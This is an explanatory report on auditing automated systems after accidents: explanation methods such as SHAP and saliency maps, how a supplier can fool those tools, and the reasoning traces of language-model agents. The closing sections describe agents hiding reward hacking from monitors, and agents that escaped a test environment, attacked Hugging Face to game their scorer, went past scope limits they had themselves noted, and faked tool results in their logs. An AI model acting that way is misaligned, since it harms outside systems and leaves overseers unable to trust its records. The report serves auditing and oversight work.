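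The results match the designs, but Cano Córdoba built both the original crash and the cars to illustrate the method. He describes the quotient's thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 as "reasonable arbitrary choices", and nobody has compared the scores with people's judgements of intention. The inconclusive score for the car that ignored the pedestrian is also awkward, because recklessness is probably a more common complaint about a product than a plan to hurt someone. The method shows recklessness only as a score that stays in the middle however many sequences the analyst adds.

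The quotient also depends on which cars are compared. Cano Córdoba excludes cars that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because it would be unfair to compare a normal car with one that barely moves. Including them could lower P_min. In the example of the approaching car, software with a 20% chance of hitting the pedestrian has a quotient of 0.2, but if P_min fell from 10% to zero, the quotient would rise to 0.33. A manufacturer and a victim's lawyer would therefore each have reason to argue over which cars to include.

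A high score can also come from an honest mistake. Cano Córdoba describes a car that reads 30 km/h signs as 80 and therefore speeds only in low-speed areas. Measured from outside, the car seems to intend to speed, but inspecting its perception software would show that it was trying to obey the limit. Cano Córdoba argues that other road users face the same danger whether or not the speeding is intended. That danger is a good reason to recall the car, but it doesn't justify accusing the makers of wanting people to speed.

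If investigators can obtain the training records, they should read those before calculating anything. Judson and colleagues explicitly rewarded their pathological car for crashing, and a company's records would show who had approved a similar reward. The intention quotient is more useful when such records are missing, or when a harmless-looking reward has produced harmful behaviour that nobody planned. For a neural network, however, the analyst would first have to translate its behaviour into the simpler form the method requires, and Cano Córdoba leaves open how to do this efficiently.

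### Rerunning the scene

Companies that build driving systems can also rerun a recorded scene with different software or in slightly different circumstances. After the Tempe crash, Uber fed the recorded sensor data to its new software, and Volvo simulated variations in Herzberg's movements. Rerunning a scene doesn't require reducing the software to equations, so it works with neural networks too.

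Replaying recorded data is reliable only until the new software acts differently. Suppose it brakes at 7 m/s², the limit Uber had set, as soon as it recognises the pedestrian. After t seconds, the car is behind its recorded position by

½ × 7 × t²

which is 3.5 metres after one second and 14 metres after two. From then on, the recorded images show the road from places the car would not have reached. The replay can show when the software would have started to brake, but the rest has to come from a simulation that generates new images and calculates the car's new path.

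The simulation also has to include the other people in the scene. A pedestrian might stop when she notices a car slowing down, or walk faster because she thinks the driver has seen her. A company can choose a model of her behaviour that favours its product without falsifying anything. An investigator should therefore ask for results under several models and find out who chose those models. Volvo provided such results to some extent with its 20 variations.

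To identify a cause, the investigator also has to change one thing at a time. Uber's replay changed many at once. It would have been more informative to run the old software with only the rule about discarded histories changed. If no single change prevents the collision, the investigator should test changes in pairs, since the cause may be a combination, as it was for Alice and Bob.

### Checking the test, and judging the result

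Before changing anything, investigators should run the original software on the original data and confirm that it reproduces the decision. If it does not, they may have the wrong version, or the log may lack something the software used. Judson and colleagues assume that the program and the log match the real event, so a manufacturer could defeat their method by supplying different code, unless an outside party already held a hash of the installed software.

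The original decision may also fail to reappear because software can give different outputs for the same input. Some programs use random numbers, and the output of others depends on which of two calculations finishes first. The soid tool does not work with such programs, but an investigator can run the original and altered versions many times and compare how often each makes a given decision. If the original version brakes in 30 of 100 runs and the altered version in 90, the change clearly affects braking, but the investigator cannot be certain that it would have changed the original decision.

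Strong evidence that something caused an outcome does not show that anyone was at fault. Herzberg would have lived if she had stayed at home that evening or if Volvo had never built the car, but neither fact is a reason to blame anyone. Kacianka therefore adds a standard of normal conduct, defining someone as responsible for an outcome if it would not have happened had they acted normally.

The operator in Tempe fits this definition easily, because she was breaking Uber's phone ban and an attentive driver would have had time to react. Uber's decision to discard an object's history is harder to judge. It was normal by the company's own design, but not by the stricter standard of the NTSB, which expected developers to allow for labelling mistakes. A solver can compute what the software would have done under either standard, but regulators and courts have to decide which standard the company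 should have met.

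## Explanations of the model itself as audit evidence

In the invented dusk crash, the detector gave the woman in the dark coat a score of 0.46, too low to trigger the brakes, and nothing in the company's files could show why. Testing the rules around the detector would not explain the low score, because those rules worked as intended. The investigator has to examine the model itself to find out whether her coat, the fading light or something else kept the score down.

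EASA expects companies to prepare for such questions. Objective EXP-03 in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the concept paper discussed earlier, asks the applicant to identify and document the methods it will use to explain the model as a whole, its individual outputs, or both. To explain a whole image-recognition network, the paper suggests methods such as displaying the small patterns the network detects and generating images that activate part of it as strongly as possible. For a single output, it suggests methods such as saliency maps and simpler models that approximate the network near one input.

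EASA calls this list illustrative and expects it to change as research advances. EXP-03 does not specify how accurate an explanation has to be, so an applicant could document a method properly and still leave the certifier unsure what its results prove. The future regulations may have the same gap, because EASA is basing its rulemaking on the same issue of the concept paper.

### Maps of what mattered in an image

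A saliency map shows which parts of an image had the most influence on a model's output. The simplest way to make one is to cover a small area, run the model again and see how far the score falls. Cima and colleagues did this by moving a plain rectangle across a photograph of a helicopter. Their aircraft detector's confidence that the picture contained a helicopter was 91% with the rectangle in one position and 99% with it in another, so the area covered in the first position mattered more.

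An auditor can repeat this test, and every number in it comes from running the real model. But a street camera never produces a picture with a blank rectangle in it, and the model may respond to the rectangle itself. The map can also miss areas the model uses when any one of them is enough on its own. If the model can identify a helicopter from either the rotor or the tail, covering one of them barely changes the score.

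A faster method calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the score g changes as each pixel x changes slightly:

w = ∂g/∂x

A large value of w means that a tiny change in that pixel would move the score a lot. It is weak evidence about the effect of large changes, such as replacing a dark coat with a white one.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no access to the model's internals. It divides the image into patches, greys out random combinations of them and records the score each time. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results and reports the weights. In symbols, it looks for the simple model s that makes

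L(f, s) + Ω(s)

as small as possible. L measures how badly s matches the real model f for inputs close to the original, and Ω measures how complicated s is. A very simple s is easy to read but usually matches f only over a small range of inputs.

Some saliency maps look convincing even though they have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues compared a trained network's maps with maps made after replacing its parameters with random numbers, and with maps from a network trained on shuffled labels. A method that explains what the network learned should give clearly different maps in both tests. According to Cima and colleagues, the gradient method and the popular Grad-CAM method passed, but guided backpropagation, which produces tidier pictures, failed.

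A map can pass these tests and still be of little use, because it shows where the network found something but not what it found there. Cima and colleagues reproduce an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, with two maps of the same photograph of a husky. One was supposed to show why the picture might contain a husky, and the other why it might contain a flute, but the two maps looked much alike.

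### Dividing the score between inputs

The most widely used form of feature attribution borrows a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint project. Each person receives the average amount they add across every order in which the group could have assembled. To explain a model, the method treats the inputs as the people and the model's output as the proceeds.

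Suppose a braking model has two inputs: whether the camera reports a person and whether the lidar reports an object. The table gives the model's score for each combination. In the event under investigation, the camera reported a person, the lidar reported an object, and the score was 0.90.

| Camera reports a person | Lidar reports an object | Braking score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | 0.30 |
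| No | Yes | 0.20 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 |

If the camera's report comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, a gain of 0.20, and the lidar then adds 0.60. If the lidar's report comes first, it adds 0.10 and the camera then adds 0.70. The averages are

camera: (0.20 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.45

lidar: (0.60 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.35

They add up to 0.80, the difference between the actual score and the score when neither sensor reports anything. For a model with a set N of n inputs, the value for input i is

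φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the others have reference values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations to try, so practical tools estimate the values. The best known is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

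Suppose the car brakes when the score reaches 0.50. The table shows that without the lidar the score would have been 0.30, so the car would not have braked. An investigator who instead subtracted the lidar's 0.35 from 0.90 would get 0.55 and wrongly conclude that the car would still have braked. To find out what would have happened without the lidar, an investigator should run the model without it.

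The values also depend on the reference. The calculation above compares the event with an empty road. An analyst could instead compare it with a road where the lidar reports an object, such as a parked car. The lidar's report then matches the reference, so its value is zero, and the camera's value is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. Both calculations are correct for the same model and event.

### A model that hides its reasons

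In one of the ventilator networks described earlier, ethnicity received an attribution close to zero. This should reassure an auditor only if the supplier could not have manipulated the attribution. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a supplier could do this.

Both tools run the model on altered inputs, many of which could not occur in reality. To explain a prediction about an adult, for example, a tool might change the age to three months and leave the weight at 90 kilograms. The researchers' deceptive model has a part that recognises such artificial cases and a separate rule for each kind of input:

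e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and h(x) if x looks artificial

The rule f is biased and h is harmless. People are affected only by f, while the explanation tool sees mostly h.

The researchers tried this on several datasets, including COMPAS, which contains records of US criminal defendants. They built models with a deliberate racial bias and counted how often LIME or SHAP ranked each feature among the top three. The tools could be led to report harmless features instead of the real basis for the predictions.

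Computing the Shapley values exactly would not help, as the two-input calculation shows. Suppose a ventilator model's output depends on ethnicity alone for real patients, and an output of 1 means "not ready". The tool mixes the patient's values with those of a reference patient. The model classifies both mixtures as artificial and bases its output for them on blood pressure alone, which is high in the patient and normal in the reference.

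| Ethnicity from | Blood pressure from | Looks real? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | Yes | 0 |
| Patient | Reference | No | 0 |
| Reference | Patient | No | 1 |
| Patient | Patient | Yes | 1 |

Adding the patient's ethnicity never changes the output, whichever value comes first, so ethnicity gets a value of 0. Blood pressure gets a value of 1, although it played no part in the decision.

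Publishing a hash of the model would not expose the trick, because the company would be running the model it had registered. An auditor would do better to compare the outputs for real patients who are similar except in ethnicity, and to read the code around the model. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence for the explanation tools themselves. A defence that works against the 2019 attack is useful, but it gives no assurance against a supplier who designs a different attack.

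### When the company chooses the explanation

A company may not need a deceptive model to mislead an auditor. Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that the company providing an explanation and the people demanding it usually have opposing interests. Realistic cases also allow many different explanations, with no agreed way to pick the true one. The company can therefore choose the explanation that suits it and defend every step it took to produce it.

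In the braking example, a lidar manufacturer accused of causing a false alarm would prefer the second reference, because it gives the lidar a value of zero, while the victim's lawyer would prefer the first. Bordt and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot achieve the purpose of laws that require transparency, and that other mechanisms would often work better.

This argument has less force when an independent auditor holds the model and fixes the method, the reference and the settings before seeing any results, because the company then cannot select them. The auditor still has to justify the choice of reference, and another competent auditor might choose a different one.

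One response is to measure whether different methods agree. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) describes a fraud-detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day. Pathak scored its explanations on how much of the prediction the main features accounted for, whether SHAP and LIME ranked the features alike, and whether similar decisions kept similar explanations over time. By this measure, 23% of all decisions lacked an adequate explanation, as did 62% of those in the category with the highest regulatory risk.

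Breaking the figures down by risk is sensible because an average can hide poor explanations for the decisions that matter most. But the evidence is one author's account of one system, and none of the three scores tests whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Slack and colleagues' method can deceive both SHAP and LIME, so agreement between the two proves little if the supplier had a reason to mislead.

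### What attribution cannot guarantee

Attribution methods have limits even when they are used honestly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the output and the reference output, as they did in the braking example. It is linear if its values for the sum of two models equal the sums of its values for each model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

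They prove that such a method can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks when the model may be moderately complex, a condition neural networks easily meet. The tasks include working out how the output responds to small changes and identifying features the model should not use.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two pedestrian detectors take one input, the brightness of a person's coat, on a scale that starts at 0. Both give a score of 0.20 at the reference brightness of 0 and 0.50 at the actual brightness of 10. Because brightness is the only input, completeness requires its attribution to be 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 for both detectors.

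| Brightness | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 10 (actual) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

A slightly brighter coat would have raised the score from detector A but not from detector B. An auditor cannot tell from the value of 0.30 which detector the company has installed, and so could be wrong to conclude from the positive value that a brighter coat would have raised the score. Running the model once at a brightness of 11 answers the question. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it.

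The theorem shows that these methods can fail, not that they always do. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attribution breaks down even for very simple functions that contain a single group of correlated features. The braking model is similar because its two sensors have most of their effect together.

To fix this, the paper gives one value to a whole group. If the camera and the lidar form a group, their joint value is 0.80, which is exactly how much the score drops when both are removed. Someone still has to find the right groups, so the paper proposes networks that learn them during training. This would help with a new system, but an investigator usually has to explain a network that someone else has already built.

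### Faults that explanations have exposed

These objections all concern what an auditor may conclude from an explanation that looks reasonable, but one that looks wrong can be useful immediately. In a well-known test from the LIME paper, a classifier labelled a husky as a wolf, and the saliency map showed that it had relied on the snow in the background. Cima and colleagues describe a case from Daedalean's own work in which an aircraft detector mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. The training images had included Robinson R66 helicopters, whose rotors sit on a part shaped somewhat like a cone.

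In both discoveries, the explanation did not need to be complete because it only had to suggest a fault, which someone could then confirm, for instance by showing the detector more traffic cones. Showing that a model has no such fault takes much more evidence. Cima and colleagues recommend starting by assuming that the model uses its data in a way that does not match its operating conditions, then gathering enough evidence to reject this, which requires more than one map that looks sensible.

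A program that generates pictures to activate part of a network can produce many different ones, and researchers tend to publish those that are easiest to interpret. An auditor should therefore ask how many pictures the company generated and who picked the ones in the file. It also helps to decide beforehand what would count as a fault, because people readily find a sensible pattern in a map when they expect to see one.

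### What certification experts accept

Certification experts make a similar distinction. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland between January and March 2024 for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*. All had some knowledge of both certification and AI, and most had worked with explanation methods.

The interviewees had successfully used these methods to find errors and bias, to check during development that a model behaved plausibly, and to understand their data. They disagreed about the methods' role in certification. Some expected explanations to have little influence, because regulators can set limits on measured performance and because the methods are not robust enough for complex models. Others argued that certification exists to prevent dangerous defects, so it should include tools that find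 them. Even these interviewees saw explanations as a small piece of evidence alongside testing, formal verification and human inspection.

Hardly any of the interviewees thought that explanations could provide assurance of safety. Certification depends on complete and correct information, and explanation methods don't guarantee that their output is either. Interviewees had also seen methods give different results when repeated, or contradict each other about the same decision. Many used SHAP anyway because it is free and easy to run. Almost all doubted that anyone could truly measure explainability, which would make it hard for a regulator to set a pass mark.

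Two interviewees saw a problem with how certifiers normally work, which is to check whether a manufacturer's evidence satisfies the standard and assume that the evidence is correct. That assumption is reasonable for a brake test record, but an explanation can be wrong even if the manufacturer produced it honestly, and a certifier who only checks that the file contains one would not notice. Either manufacturers have to guarantee that their explanations are correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible at present, or certifiers have to learn enough about explanation methods to judge them.

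Another interviewee noted that conventional testing relies on one well-chosen test representing a whole class of similar cases. With a learned model, nobody knows which cases the model treats as similar. The same doubt applies to explanations, since a sensible map for one pedestrian does not guarantee a sensible map for the next.

The researchers recruited interviewees through their own contacts and were too confident in saying that more interviews with similar experts would have added nothing. Still, the interviewees had professional reasons to favour explanation methods, so their doubts carry some weight. Their views also match those of the Siemens safety specialists described earlier, who wanted explanations to support a safety argument but not to establish it.

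Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, who work in engineering and fluid mechanics, are more hopeful. In *Explainable AI* (2026), they expect explanations combined with causal analysis to make automated systems auditable. Their best evidence is a study in which SHAP identified the most important structures in a turbulent flow. Engineers used these structures to train a controller, which worked very well. The explanation therefore led to a testable prediction, which the experiment confirmed.

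Auditors could ask for tests of that kind. If a company claims that its detector recognises people by their outline, the auditor can blur the outline and see whether the score falls. Vinuesa and colleagues themselves warn that some explanations are illusory and need rigorous checks for faithfulness and stability. In a 2026 paper, EASA proposes that if an organisation relies on an AI-based tool's output for safety without independently verifying it, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The same principle would suit explanation tools, whether or not they use AI.

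### Models that people can read

Rudin would avoid most of these problems by not using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be a copy of the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the reader cannot be sure that it is right about the case at hand.

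Rudin gives the example of a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. The list predicts an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Rudin reports that these rules were about as accurate as the proprietary COMPAS score. An auditor who reads them can immediately object to the use of sex as a predictor, which an attribution might hide.

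Readable models are more practical for tasks with few inputs. In their overview of machine learning methods, Delseny and colleagues describe weighted sums as easy to interpret but poor at tasks that are complex or have very many inputs. Decision trees are fast but unstable, so a small change in the training data can produce different rules. Neural networks are effective with large inputs such as images. For a ventilator model with a few dozen measurements, an auditor could reasonably ask the company to try a readable model first and report the difference in accuracy. For a model that takes millions of pixels as input, a rule that anyone could read is unlikely.

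Rudin's group has also designed networks that compare an input with learned examples, called prototypes. A reviewer can look at the prototypes, but the comparison still takes place inside a neural network. Cima and colleagues leave readable models out of their report because they assume simpler models could not perform well enough for the applications they consider. The assumption is plausible for detecting aircraft in images, but Daedalean sells neural networks, so a certifier should ask for test results instead of accepting it.

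### Proving that some features were enough

A stricter kind of explanation identifies a set of features and proves that they were enough to produce the output. For example, the junction rule in the earlier counterfactual test sent the automated car forward at every distance from 0 to 30 metres when given a right turn signal, so the signal alone was sufficient within that range.

For a model f and an input x, a set of features A is sufficient if

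f(x′) = f(x) for every possible input x′ that has the same values as x for all the features in A

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it makes it insufficient. A decision may have more than one minimal set. In the two-sensor braking model, suppose neither sensor reports anything and the car does not brake. The lack of a camera report is sufficient to explain the decision, because without one the score cannot exceed 0.20. The lack of a lidar report is also sufficient, because without one the score cannot exceed 0.30. A company that shows an auditor only one of these explanations has proved that one reason is sufficient but has omitted the other.

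For images, the definition is too demanding, because "every possible input" includes pictures in which every other pixel is random noise. VeriX, a method that Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett published in 2023, therefore limits the changes. If the output is a number, the set A must satisfy

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

for every x′ that keeps the pixels in A fixed and changes each of the others by at most ε. If the output is a label, the label must stay the same.

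VeriX starts with every pixel in the set and considers them one at a time. For each pixel, a solver looks for permitted changes to that pixel and those already removed that would alter the output too much. If none exist, VeriX removes the pixel from the set. If the solver finds such changes, the pixel stays and the altered image serves as a counterexample. VeriX tries the pixels that seem to matter least first, which tends to leave a smaller set.

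The method was tested on handwritten digits, traffic signs and a network that helps a taxiing aircraft by estimating its distance from the centre of the runway. An auditor of the taxiing network would want the remaining pixels to lie on the runway markings. If they lay on the sky or the grass, the auditor would have found a fault, because the proof would show that irrelevant scenery had determined the estimate.

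Computing time limits the method to small images. A 50-by-30-pixel image needs up to 1,500 solver queries, one per pixel, which would take 25 minutes at one second each. One of the imaginary car's two-megapixel images would take about 23 days at the same speed, and larger networks make each query harder. A 2024 successor, VeriX+, reduced the size of the explanations by 38% on traffic signs and the time by 90% on handwritten digits. With the same 90% reduction, the car's image would still take more than two days.

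VeriX+ also found that unusually large explanations tended to accompany wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs. An investigator could treat an unusually large explanation as a warning sign without relying on its individual pixels.

The proof's value as evidence depends on ε, the most that each pixel outside the explanation may change. If ε is zero, those pixels can't change at all, so even an empty set of pixels is sufficient and the explanation provides no information. A small ε might cover slight camera noise but not a shadow across the runway. The company should therefore derive ε from the operating conditions, and the auditor should check how it did so.

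Solvers can also prove a rule for a whole range of inputs, which is closer to what a certifier needs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes Reluplex, the first solver of its kind designed for deep neural networks. Researchers used it to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Those networks had only a few inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. It is much harder to write a similar property for a network that processes camera images, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

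### Which claims each method can support

EASA wants evidence that a model has no safety gaps across its operating conditions. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing those conditions into small boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each. Ten conditions, such as brightness and distance, with ten ranges each would produce ten billion boxes. A saliency map explains the model's output for one image in one box, so even a large collection of good maps cannot support the claim that there are no gaps.

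The table matches each method to narrower claims that it can support.

| Method | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support | Check to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | This area may have affected this score | The model used the area for a good reason | Repeat the map with random parameters; make realistic changes to the area and rerun the model |
| LIME or SHAP | This input deserves investigation | The decision would have been the same without the input; the model is unbiased | Fix the settings in advance; rerun the model with the input changed; compare similar real cases |
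| Generated images | The model responds to an unwanted pattern | No other unwanted patterns exist | Test real images that contain the pattern; ask how many images the company generated |
| Readable model | The model applied this rule | The rule is safe, or its inputs were correct | Check the inputs and the installed version; test the rule's results |
| Proof of sufficiency | No permitted change to the other features would have altered this output | The model behaves well for other inputs or larger changes | Justify the permitted changes; confirm that the proof concerns the installed model |

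The investigator of the dusk crash could begin with a saliency map. Suppose it shows that the woman's face and legs raised the detector's score and that her coat contributed almost nothing. The detector might have failed to separate the dark coat from the road, or it might perform poorly on everybody in that light, and the map would not show which.

The investigator then edits the image in two ways. With a pale coat in the same light, the score rises from 0.46 to 0.48, still below the threshold of 0.50. With the original coat in midday light, it rises to 0.71. This suggests that the light, more than the coat, kept the score low, provided that the detector scores edited images as it would real photographs. The investigator can check this by photographing a volunteer in both coats on the same road, at dusk and at noon.

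None of this shows that the shortage of dusk images in the training data caused the high miss rate at dusk. To test that, the company could train the detector several times on the original data and several times with more dusk images, then compare the misses on new pictures taken at dusk. The repetition is needed because training involves chance. If adding dusk images reduces the misses every time, the shortage probably contributed to the high rate, and the people who wrote "after sunset" in the data requirement would need to explain that choice.

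## Records and stated reasoning of language-model agents

The pedestrian detector in the dusk crash produced only a score, but a language model writes text, some of which reads like an explanation. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes a series of actions with tools towards a goal. Its reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, is the text the model writes before each action. Anyone can read a trace without a saliency map or a solver, so an investigator may too readily accept it as the reason for the action.

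### What changes when an agent decides

Suppose a hospital agent has to arrange a follow-up scan. It searches the patient's file, asks the radiology department's agent whether there is any objection, and orders a scan with contrast dye. The patient has poor kidney function, and the dye makes it worse.

The explanation has to cover several steps rather than a single output. The first agent may have missed a blood test during its search, the radiology agent may have given a wrong answer, or the first agent may have had all the facts and still placed the wrong order. Each step depends on the results of earlier ones, so a small early mistake can lead to a harmful action much later.

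Rerunning an agent may not reproduce its mistake, because language models usually generate text partly at random. If an agent has a 98% chance of repeating its choice at each of 50 steps, the chance that a second run follows the same path is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. It is better to restore the recorded text up to one step and rerun that step many times.

Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping a version history of an agent's prompts, document indexes, tool definitions and safety policies, as well as its model. Changing any of these can change what the agent does, even if the model's parameters stay the same.

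An investigator may have four kinds of record to work with.

| Record | In the hospital example | What it can show | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | The file search, its results and the order for the scan | What the agent did and what came back | Why the agent did it |
| Messages | The radiology agent's reply, "no objection" | What one agent told or asked another | Whether the reply affected the order, or who really sent it |
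| Reasoning trace | "Kidney function is normal, so contrast is fine" | Facts and aims the model wrote down before acting | Facts and aims that influenced the model without appearing in the text |
| Internal activations | The numbers the network computed while processing the blood test | Whether the network held information about the test | Whether that information affected the order, unless an analyst alters it and reruns the step |

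Activations take up too much space to store routinely. A model with 80 layers, each producing 8,192 two-byte numbers per token (a word or part of a word), would generate about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 terabytes per million tokens. Preserving the full text and the model's parameters matters more, because an engineer who has both can usually recompute the activations later.

### How often a trace leaves out the reason

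A model writes its reasoning trace before acting and uses it as input for what follows, so the trace is not a post hoc explanation. The trace can therefore influence the action, but so can other things.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave multiple-choice questions to two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a user's suggestion that the answer was C. Others implied that the model had improper access to the answer. The researchers took the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer and calculated

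faithfulness = switched answers whose trace admits using the hint / all switched answers

The average was 25% for Claude and 39% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings where the scoring rewarded incorrect answers suggested by hints. The model learned to exploit this flaw in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six settings, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

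An agent on a long task has more use for written notes than a model answering a multiple-choice question, which it can often do without writing anything down. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied agents that cheated on programming tasks. A second model that read the agent's reasoning caught about 95% of cases of two common forms of cheating, compared with 60% for a model that saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the agent for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

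*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, found that reasoning traces helped with monitoring across a wider range of models and tests, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. But in September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor.

An auditor can give considerable weight to a trace in which the model admits to something, but much less to one without an admission. The auditor should also ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised the content of traces during training, since such training can teach a model to leave things out.

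In the hospital example, the investigator should first compare the sentence about normal kidney function with the search results. If the results included the blood test and it was abnormal, the trace is wrong about the facts. To test whether the radiology agent's reply mattered, the investigator could remove it from the recorded text and rerun the next step a hundred times. If the agent still ordered the dye in nearly every run, the reply probably made little difference.

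### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Few incidents involving agents have been investigated in such detail, although the system they broke into was not safety-critical.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring first alerted the company to the attack. The company did not know at first whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI, its staff found Hugging Face credentials on July 20 among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. As with Volvo's and Uber's data in Tempe, the match was convincing because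 the records belonged to different companies.

OpenAI's records also show that it could have acted earlier. On June 27, a security alert led its staff to agents that were using a shared software store as a message board during the same type of test. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI paused such tests in early July after finding a more serious breach, then resumed them on July 7. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the significance of the messages at the time.

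### Who took part, and how complete the records were

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. Around 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released publicly.

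The investigators could not have established this from the first records they received. These were about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, METR took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. It could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later traced six of the 15 and estimated from a larger sample that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

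OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR already had some of them. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR found the exact action behind 93 and the probable sender of six more. METR estimates that it had slightly over 90% of the board's activity, with the rest missing mainly because some transcripts had gaps or ended early.

Other auditors could use this test whenever a company chooses the evidence, but they would need a second record that the company did not filter in the same way. In this case, that record was the message board.

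The messages alone could also have misled investigators about who did what. Agents chose their own names, and on July 13 one admitted to accidentally impersonating another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. METR was at first unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent, and became more confident only after tracing the messages to the transcripts.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates were good enough to follow the attack over several days, but would be less useful for determining the order of events a few seconds apart.

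### What the agents were apparently trying to do

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacking agents' actions from logs. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company infers that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning traces, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

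METR used an AI model to label the reasons in the traces of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Information about the scorer or access to it was a reason in 97 traces, and solutions or other agents' transcripts were a reason in 89. When limited to one main motive per agent, the model labeled the scorer as the motive for about 60% of agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Both accounts could therefore be partly right. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully and says the two motives were often hard to separate.

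The traces are stronger evidence that the agents recognised the limits of their task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing it. METR found several more such statements. An action log would show that the agents crossed a boundary, but not that they had first mentioned it in their reasoning.

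METR found little sign in the traces that agents were trying to deceive people, as opposed to automatic checks. The experiments with hints are a reason not to conclude from this that such attempts were rare. The agents wrote openly about cheating, but that does not show they were equally open about everything else.

### False entries and unanswered questions

Some agents also falsified the record of their actions. Their traces show that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, although OpenAI had set up no such check. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%) contain tool results that an agent faked. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST".

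All the false entries METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique. METR looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out. A tamper-evident log would not have prevented the false entries, because they were already false when the system recorded them. The investigators recognised some of them partly because the agents had openly discussed the faking in their reasoning and messages.

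Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Using another developer's models for part of the analysis would have provided a useful check.

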